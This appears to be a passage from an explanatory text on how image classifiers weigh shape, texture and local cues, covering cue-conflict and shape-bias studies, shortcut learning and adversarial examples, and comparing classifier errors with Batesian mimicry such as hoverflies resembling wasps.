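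A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and the patch of skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9%, followed by indri, a kind of lemur, with 26.4% and black swan with 9.6%. All the other labels, including every breed of cat, received about 0.1% in total.

Researchers create cue-conflict images by altering pictures, so they aren't natural look-alikes, and they differ from the usual adversarial examples because the changes aren't meant to flip a particular classifier's answer. The images have no single correct label. If one has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, "cat" and "elephant" are both reasonable answers, and the researchers record which one a classifier gives.

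### Shape bias and the answers it leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, such as fur or a crowd of bottles, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly. They then generated five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

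Ten people viewed the images in a dark booth. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the viewer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. The networks classified the same images, with ImageNet's 1,000 labels mapped to the 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

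People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A separate group of people, told to ignore the shape and pick the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue, and there can be many of these. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Out of 1,200 images, that comes to:

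| Answer matches | Images | Counts towards shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 140 | yes |
| texture | 581 | yes |
| neither | 479 | no |

The shape bias is 140 / (140 + 581), or about 19%. It covers only 721 images and excludes the other 479, on which the network gave a label that matched neither source picture. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

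Two very different classifiers can also have the same shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, and another that matches them on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first recognises either cue in only 10% of images. This matters for look-alikes because a classifier can only confuse a hoverfly with a wasp if it can recognise something wasp-like.

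### Silhouettes, glass animals and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, combined shape and texture more simply. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of a different object. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with a zebra's stripes. The network, VGG-19, chose from the full list of 1,000 labels.

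VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five of the 40 pictures and the texture for four. By the formula above, this is a shape bias of 56%, so the network would count as shape-biased even though it matched neither cue on the other 31 pictures. The correct shape label ranked 209th on average. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the experiment as showing that networks classified by texture when the two cues conflicted, but these figures don't support such a definite conclusion.

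Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two relevant labels, regardless of rank. The texture label was more probable for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. Shape was ahead for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. The researchers suggest several reasons for this difference. Texture is a better guide to animals because a leopard's fur hardly varies, whereas sofas come in any fabric. Animals also bend, which makes their outlines less consistent, and many tools have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer. Most mimics are animals that resemble other animals, so the animal result is more relevant here, though it comes from 20 pictures and a single network.

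To test VGG-19 without familiar surface textures, Baker and colleagues showed it glass figurines, line drawings and plain black silhouettes. The correct label reached its top five for only two of the 20 figurines and two of the 40 drawings. It labelled a glass otter "oxygen mask" and a glass polar bear "can opener". It managed 20 of the 40 silhouettes, so it was getting some information from the outline. But it labelled a simplified bear with many straight edges "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which are objects with straight edges but a very different overall shape. The researchers concluded that the network used short pieces of contour, not the way they fit together.

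They tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. When they rearranged the parts of each silhouette, destroying its overall shape, the network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten people given one second per picture recognised about 28% of the rearranged objects, compared with 97% of intact ones. (The 28% is the average from the paper's table and matches its abstract, but the main text gives 23%.) In the reverse test, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People had no difficulty recognising the objects, but the network could no longer classify them.

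The contrast is striking, but the scoring favoured the network, which was allowed five guesses while people had one. Moving the parts also more than halved the average probability VGG-19 gave the correct label, so the network was somewhat sensitive to their arrangement. Six silhouettes are too few to establish that it had no access to global shape.

### Training data and larger models

The two 2018 studies leave open whether convolution itself favours texture. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training pictures, and found that training a ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two disagree. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large copy of another, such as a big H made of little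 S's. The large and small letters differ only in scale, so neither is harder by design. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training.

The texture bias therefore seems to come largely from how people train networks on ImageNet. One cause is random cropping, which often shows the network only part of a picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no complete outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

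The researchers eventually reached a shape bias of 62.2% by combining larger crops and longer training with colour distortion, blur and noise. This was a real gain in the use of shape, because the share of all answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%. Other increases were less impressive. When the researchers put half of the training pictures through an edge filter, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because texture matches fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. Shape matches rose by only about one percentage point, to 12.8%.

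Larger models trained on other data no longer show the preference for texture found in the networks of 2018. Kim and colleagues ran the original cue-conflict images through six vision transformers. Three were DINOv2 models, which learn from pictures without labels, and all three classified the images by shape significantly more often than by texture. The other three were OpenCLIP models, trained in the same way as CLIP. One of these also showed a preference for shape, and two did not differ reliably from an even split. These tests show the direction of a preference but not its size, though even an even split is well above ResNet-50's 22%.

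### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test shows which of two conflicting cues a classifier follows, but the classifier may also depend on the other cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test also skews the results in three ways. The transferred texture brings colour and bits of contour with it. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture receives more texture than shape. People gave their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

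Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, provide evidence for the second objection. They removed the background texture from cue-conflict images and left the object unchanged. Although the networks were the same, shape bias rose substantially across a broad range of them, by about as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test.

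Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy survives:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue suppressed}}{\text{accuracy on the original pictures}}$$

They suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall layout but leaves large parts intact, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while mostly sparing strong edges, and suppressed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. They applied these changes to 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories. This time, the twenty participants chose from written category names and could press a "not clear" button. The table gives relative accuracy in per cent.

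| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

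The second column gives the main evidence against the texture hypothesis. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each square in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. That is large enough to show fur or stripes, so a network that needed only texture should have stayed accurate, but the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. With squares of about 75 pixels, it lost only 17%. It apparently needed pieces of objects larger than a patch of surface but smaller than the whole object, which is close to what Baker and colleagues had proposed.

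The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks, because the manipulations differ in strength. On the researchers' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, but a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture. A harsher texture filter might have done more damage. (The shuffle also creates false edges where the squares meet, as the researchers acknowledge.)

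Comparing people and networks within a column avoids this problem, since both saw the same altered pictures. With the texture filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This network depends more on texture than people do, but it also depends on local shape, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The gap between networks and people narrows with modern training and almost disappears for CLIP.

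The photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, and look-alikes are by definition less clear-cut. How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other collections and found that networks for satellite and aerial pictures relied more on texture, while those for medical pictures often relied heavily on colour. For flowers and pet breeds, shuffling still did the most harm. We therefore can't infer which cue an insect classifier uses from a single figure for CNNs.

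### The same pieces in two arrangements

Shuffling can show that a network performs worse when the parts move, but not that it can use their arrangement to tell objects apart. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams. Each consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network can't tell the two pictures apart by counting patches of surface, because both contain the same patches.

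A diffusion model generates the anagrams by removing noise from an image in many small steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the pieces in the wolf order and once with them in the elephant order. The program puts the second estimate back into the wolf order, adds it to the first and removes the combined noise. The picture gradually comes to look like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

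A model has to label both pictures of a pair correctly to get credit for it. With $N$ pairs, the configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{N}$$

The test has 72 pairs and nine animals to choose from, so a model guessing at random would solve one pair in 81 on average. A model that answered "wolf" to both halves of every wolf and elephant pair would get half of those pictures right but solve none of the pairs. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a model gets worse at recognizing texture.

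Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, the best of which came close to the human score. ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 17, while SigLIP, which has the same design but was trained on pictures and text, solved 56, although the two transformers had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%). Training evidently determines whether a vision transformer uses its long-range connections.

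The seams between pieces can't help much in finding the answer. BagNets, convolutional networks whose features each cover a small window of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, solved only two, one and four pairs respectively. The researchers also altered a DINOv2 model that normally solved 44 pairs. Its score collapsed when they limited each patch in the middle layers to exchanging information with its nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the neighbours and allowed only distant patches.

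Across all the models, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so either one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely affected the configural score. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately altered inputs, had much the same effect. A network can therefore become harder to attack and gain shape bias without getting better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

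The style of the pictures may also affect the scores. The anagrams are black-on-grey paintings, which are rare in ImageNet but probably much more common in SigLIP's web training data. Some of the gap between 17 and 56 pairs might therefore reflect familiarity with paintings. Testing both models on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals, in the same style, would show how much.

### A proposed replacement for the cue-conflict test

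Kim and colleagues accept much of this criticism and add to it. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. They attribute the low agreement to ambiguous images, but part of the cause may be that people find it hard to ignore shape, as the instructed group in the 2018 study did.

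They also object to the short list of labels. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, but the list contains only cat and dog, the experiment records "cat". Across the convolutional networks they tested, accuracy on the cue-conflict images averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all the labels available, and 20% and 30% with the short list. Putting those averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the short list, so restricting the labels can more than double the apparent use of shape.

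Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories and presents each cue separately. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. The score depends on the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Each model gets separate scores for shape and texture, so a model that is poor at both no longer gets the same result as one that is good at both.

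On this test the basic ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues. Adversarial training produced no significant change in preference, which fits the anagram results. But Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each training method, which can't show that those expectations were right. The test also compares a model's performance on clocks with its performance on strawberries, so a model that recognizes clocks better will seem to prefer shape. The 0.49 therefore depends on the 20 categories chosen, and a different selection could raise or lower it.

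### Borrowed surfaces and borrowed outlines

If classifiers err on look-alikes that copy the cue they rely on, a classifier that relies on texture should misclassify animals with a copied surface pattern, such as a fly with a wasp's bands. One that relies on overall shape should misclassify animals with a copied outline, such as a spider with the narrow-waisted body of an ant. The later work adds a third case, in which a classifier relies on local shape. A few wasp-like curves on a peacock spider's abdomen could fool it, even if they were in the wrong places for a face.

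This inference comes from experiments with cats, clocks and paintings, and it could fail for insects. Either shape or texture is enough to tell a cat from an elephant, but many insects have nearly the same outline, so a classifier trained on them may learn to use details that the experiments never varied. A good mimic may also copy surface, outline and arrangement. Recognizing shape better would then not help the classifier, and might make the confusion worse.

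The spider, moth and butterfly studies described earlier did not vary outline and surface separately, so they do not test the prediction. The experiment with artificial leaf-like wings did vary them separately, but it tested birds rather than classifiers. A direct test could use photographs of hoverflies, wasps and some flies that resemble neither. If the bands cause the confusion, smoothing or recolouring them should make a texture-reliant classifier label fewer hoverflies as wasps, with a smaller effect on a shape-reliant one. Results for the other flies would show whether the editing had simply made every insect harder to recognise.

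## Why learned cues can be exploited

Yellow and black bands are good evidence of a wasp, so a hoverfly benefits from having them. Birds and classifiers both rely on cues that are usually, but not always, correct. How easily a look-alike misleads them depends on which cues they use and how much weight they give each one.

### Combining two cues

Probability theory has a rule for combining cues. It starts from the prior odds, the ratio of wasps to hoverflies before anyone looks at the picture, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue. The likelihood ratio is how often wasps show the cue, divided by how often hoverflies do. With $b$ for bands and $a$ for short, stubby antennae,

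$$\frac{P(\text{wasp}\mid b,a)}{P(\text{hoverfly}\mid b,a)} = \frac{P(\text{wasp})}{P(\text{hoverfly})}\times\frac{P(b\mid\text{wasp})}{P(b\mid\text{hoverfly})}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{wasp})}{P(a\mid\text{hoverfly})}$$

The rule assumes that the cues are independent within each category, so that a banded hoverfly is as likely as any other hoverfly to have short antennae.

Suppose, using invented figures, that wasps and hoverflies are equally common, that an insect's bands alone make it 9 times as likely to be a wasp as a hoverfly, and that its antennae alone make it 30 times as likely to be a hoverfly as a wasp.

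| Cues visible | Odds, wasp to hoverfly | Probability of wasp |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| bands | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| bands and antennae | 9 to 30 | 0.23 |

If blur hides the antennae, 0.90 is the right probability for "wasp", because nine out of ten insects that look like this are wasps. The tenth is a hoverfly, and nothing in the photograph would reveal it. The right probability also depends on how common each insect is. Where hoverflies outnumber wasps by ten to one, the bands alone give odds of 0.9 to 1 that the insect is a wasp, or a probability of 0.47.

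A classifier can carry out this calculation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, with about +2.2 for the bands and −3.4 for the antennae. The total is −1.2, which softmax converts back to a probability of 0.23. But if training has left the weight on the antennae at zero, the classifier outputs 0.90 even for a sharp photograph that clearly shows them.

### How training can leave the antennae unused

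Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they assign to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct label's score is $-(1-p)$, so a training image changes the weights less as $p$ approaches 1.

Suppose the training photographs show wasps and plain flies, but no banded flies such as hoverflies. At the start, $p$ and the push are both 0.5. Once the network has learned from the bands to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. Antennae would still help the network tell hoverflies from wasps, but the training photographs now provide almost no pressure to learn them.

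*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this effect with points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the two categories, a small network learned to use only that and ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an equally extreme result for images and synthetic data in which every cue was perfectly reliable. The networks still performed perfectly when the complex cues were scrambled, but did no better than guessing when the simplest one was.

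In the hoverfly example, the antennae are the more reliable cue. With odds of 30 to 1, they are right about 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the bands, which have odds of 9 to 1. A network might still rely more on the bands if they are easier to detect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the category. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when it covered more pixels, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. Bands cover much of a hoverfly's body and antennae cover very few pixels, so a network could easily make the same mistake with insects, although none of these studies tested that.

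An imbalance in the training collection may have a similar effect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how networks train. In the simplest version, the error divides into separate patterns, each of which shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. By the time a pattern with $\lambda = 10$ is down to 1% of its initial error, one with $\lambda = 1$ still has 63%. Lim and colleagues found that when some kinds of example greatly outnumber others, the resulting shortcuts have larger eigenvalues and still strongly influence the output after training. This might apply to a collection with thousands of plain flies and a handful of hoverflies. The proofs cover linear networks, and experiments extend the results to a ResNet-18.

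Classifiers need not neglect antennae. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the label. Changing the network's activation function, the simple formula applied to each unit's output, steered training towards the digit or the photograph, though it did not completely prevent shortcuts.

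### Shortcut learning

A shortcut, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, is a decision rule that works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, but fails on pictures that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout and fell to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned positions and not shapes. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, as the researchers point out.)

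A classifier can have an excellent test score and still fail on look-alikes. If hoverflies make up 1% of the test photographs, a classifier that mislabels every one of them and nothing else is 99% accurate. Animals may learn in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcuts to blocking, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second, equally reliable signal. A bird that already avoids yellow and black bands might likewise never learn to use antennae as a cue.

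Shortcut learning is a poor explanation for misclassifying a blurred hoverfly, because the classifier has no better cue to use. It is also a doubtful explanation for the peacock spider errors, because the training pictures included correctly labelled displays. Relying on a cue shared by displays and wasp faces would have caused errors during training, and training would have reduced that reliance. The remaining errors could come from the coarse features or from a close resemblance.

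The definition also requires someone to decide which rule the network should have learned. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) makes this more precise by defining a shortcut relative to another feature, based on how the model performs on samples where the two conflict. A sharp photo of a hoverfly is a natural example, because the insect's bands favour one label and its antennae favour the other.

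### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples also exploit cues that are useful in ordinary photographs. Let $y$ be +1 for a wasp and −1 for a fly, and let $f(x)$ be a feature of picture $x$. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$:

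$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

As an invented example, suppose $f$ is +1 when a picture has bands and −1 when it doesn't, and is right 90% of the time. Scoring +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can lower this by only 0.3, the average stays positive at 0.5, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern that is right 70% of the time has an average of 0.4. If small changes can lower that by 1, it drops to −0.6 and the pattern favours the wrong label. This feature is useful but fragile, and ordinary training doesn't penalise a classifier for using it.

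To test whether such features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label they had chosen, then changed its label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

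When all the pictures in a category received the same wrong label, the network reached 43.7% accuracy. This result is more impressive because a network that had learned the visible animals would have got nearly every test picture wrong. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They then created alterations that fooled one network without affecting copies trained from different random starting values. A network trained on these scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These alterations seem to exploit quirks of one network, which the researchers call adversarial bugs, rather than patterns in the data.

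Whether an attack relies on bugs or on features depends largely on its strength. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack changed the average output of four other copies of the network, and compared this change with the usual difference between ordinary pictures of the two categories. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 of its 255 brightness steps, 39.6% of successful attacks changed the output by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8. The 2019 explanation therefore fits stronger attacks well, and the weakest ones less well.

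*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should be called features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Two papers from 2025 examine a possible cause inside the network called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so can't keep them all at right angles. For instance, the best arrangement of three features in two dimensions puts them 120° apart, so increasing one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can combine many small effects of this kind.

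*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples in toy models and a ResNet-18, and concluded that it is at least one cause. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Networks trained on similar data develop similar interference, which could explain why an attack on one often works on another. Fragile features would also explain this, so we can't tell which account is right from the fact that attacks transfer.

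Fragile features and interference best explain errors in which a classifier confuses things that people find dissimilar, such as the alligator labelled "fox squirrel". They explain less well why a classifier mistakes a hoverfly for a wasp. The hoverfly's bands are large and obvious, and they would survive any change too small for people to notice, so a classifier that used only robust features could still make this mistake.

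A classifier that discards features because an attacker could easily alter them might even do worse on natural look-alikes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small but informative parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Antennae could well belong in this group. Discarding them would make the classifier harder to attack, but in the invented example it would also raise the hoverfly's score for "wasp" from 0.23 to 0.90.

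### Ignoring a change that matters

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that classifiers are too insensitive to some changes as well as too sensitive to others. Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's label and $o(x)$ the true one, as judged by a person or some other authority. A change from $x$ to $x^*$ can then expose two opposite failures:

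| Failure | Classifier's label | True label |
|---|---|---|
| excessive sensitivity | $D(x^*) \ne D(x)$ | $o(x^*) = o(x)$ |
| excessive invariance | $D(x^*) = D(x)$ | $o(x^*) \ne o(x)$ |

The same wrong answer can show excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on the starting picture. Adding bands to a plain fly changes the label to "wasp" although the insect is still a fly, so the classifier is too sensitive to bands. If the starting picture is a wasp, and its antennae, wings and other parts are replaced with a hoverfly's, the label stays "wasp" although the insect is now a fly. The classifier is then too insensitive to those parts. For a hoverfly, invariance is often the more useful description because it highlights the evidence the classifier ignored.

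To find out how much of a picture classifiers ignore, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers and can run in reverse to recover the picture exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for ImageNet's labels, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second picture but received exactly the same probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of a ResNet-18. A related attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced the same kind of failure.

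Another of their experiments more closely resembles the bands and antennae. They added a single pixel at the left edge of each training picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the digit, then removed it at test time. In another version, they put a different type of texture behind each digit, then shuffled the textures at test time.

| Added cue | Network | Error in training | Error after the change |
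|---|---|---|---|
| pixel | ResNet | 0% | 73.8% |
| pixel | reversible network | 0% | 57.1% |
| texture | ResNet | 0% | 87.8% |
| texture | reversible network | 0.2% | 73.7% |

Guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 90%, so the ResNet trained with the textures had learned almost nothing usable about the digits, although every picture showed them. The ResNet trained with the pixel did somewhat better than guessing once the pixel was removed, so it had learned something about the shapes. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it has enough. When they added a penalty for leaving information about the label in the unused numbers, the reversible network's error without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

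The experiment supports the idea that a sufficient cue can suppress an equally visible one. But the added cues were perfectly reliable in training, which natural cues seldom are. The reversed images are also artificial, so we can't infer from them how often animals that a classifier handles badly occur in nature. That depends on which animals exist and which features they have evolved through natural selection.

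In follow-up work, Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist small alterations were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true category. The reason is easy to see for small body parts. Suppose that antennae cover 20 pixels and differ from the background by 0.2 in each of three colours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing them changes the picture by

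$$\sqrt{20 \times 3 \times 0.2^2} \approx 1.5$$

A network trained to keep its label under every change of size 2 or less has to ignore their removal, whether or not they are what identifies the insect. (These figures are again invented.)

### Attacks and errors in random noise

Adversarial examples seem strange partly because tiny changes succeed where much larger random ones usually fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two results go together. Consider a classifier whose correct and incorrect regions are separated by a flat boundary. If it mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number, the distance to the nearest error is

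$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For $\mu = 0.01$ it is about −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and typical noise moves it by $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, although 99% of those copies get the right label. Random noise spreads its movement over thousands of directions and hardly moves the picture towards the boundary, whereas an attacker puts the whole change in that one direction.

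Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most of the errors an attack could locate were about as far away as the formula predicts. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri" at 0.024, so the prediction for one wrong label can greatly overstate how safe a picture is from attack.

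The later work on adversarial bugs suggests a limit to this account. Crawford and colleagues found that slight random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of their non-transferable attacks, compared with under 5% of ordinary attacks. These non-transferable attacks also lay in sharply curved parts of the loss, which looks more like narrow pockets than one side of a flat boundary. Error rates in noise may therefore be less informative about them.

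This account makes attacks seem less strange, because an attacker may just be finding the nearest part of a region that also contains ordinary mistakes. But we can't use it to calculate a classifier's resistance to attack from its error rate on look-alikes. The formula requires the error rate on noisy copies of one photograph. A hoverfly is not a noisy copy of a wasp or a plain fly, and a 20% error rate on peacock spiders likewise has no corresponding $\sigma$.

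Ford and colleagues also assume that noise never changes the correct label. This is reasonable for a panda, but enough noise can hide a hoverfly's antennae, and the right answer is then "unsure". The kind of degradation also matters, since adversarial training helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy from about 85% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast.

### How mimicry differs from an attack

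A mimic and an attacker both gain when a change in appearance alters the response of a receiver or a classifier. The comparison is useful up to a point, and the main differences are these:

| | Batesian mimicry | Typical attack on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the predators that hunt the mimic | a particular trained model, or others like it |
| Size of the change | no fixed limit, and usually visible | kept below $\varepsilon$, and often invisible to people |
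| Feedback | survival and reproduction over generations | the model's outputs or gradients, during the attack |
| Target's adjustment | predators learn and evolve | none until someone retrains the model |

Many animals settle disputes by comparing size, so an animal gains if its markings make it look bigger. Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, simulated a rival's judgement of size with a small convolutional network. They placed a simple model bird, between 20 and 40 pixels tall, in 40,000 pictures with natural backgrounds, varying its position, angle and brightness. They then trained the network to estimate the bird's height.

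To imitate evolution, they calculated how each pixel of the bird affected the estimated height $s$, averaged this over 128 pictures, and adjusted the bird's pattern $q$ accordingly:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\frac{\partial s(x_j)}{\partial q}$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$th picture and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Many attacks on classifiers work this way, except that here the pattern had to succeed against many backgrounds and had no limit $\varepsilon$. Over many steps the birds developed stronger edges, darker centres and colours that were absent from the training pictures.

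Small, medium and large birds all came to look much bigger to the network, but their size ranking stayed the same, so a rival could still tell which bird was largest. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that larger birds kept their advantage because they had more pixels to modify.

Patterns developed to fool one network usually also fooled four others trained from different starting values, as well as networks with a different activation function. They did not fool a network that had barely been trained, which suggests that they exploited something the networks had learned. Similarly, hoverflies' bands evolved under pressure from predators but may also fool software that learned separately to recognise wasps. However, the simulated networks all learned the same task from the same kind of pictures, whereas a bird's experience is very different from that of software trained to classify insects. The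 simulation makes it more plausible that a pattern that fools birds could also fool such software, but it does not test this.

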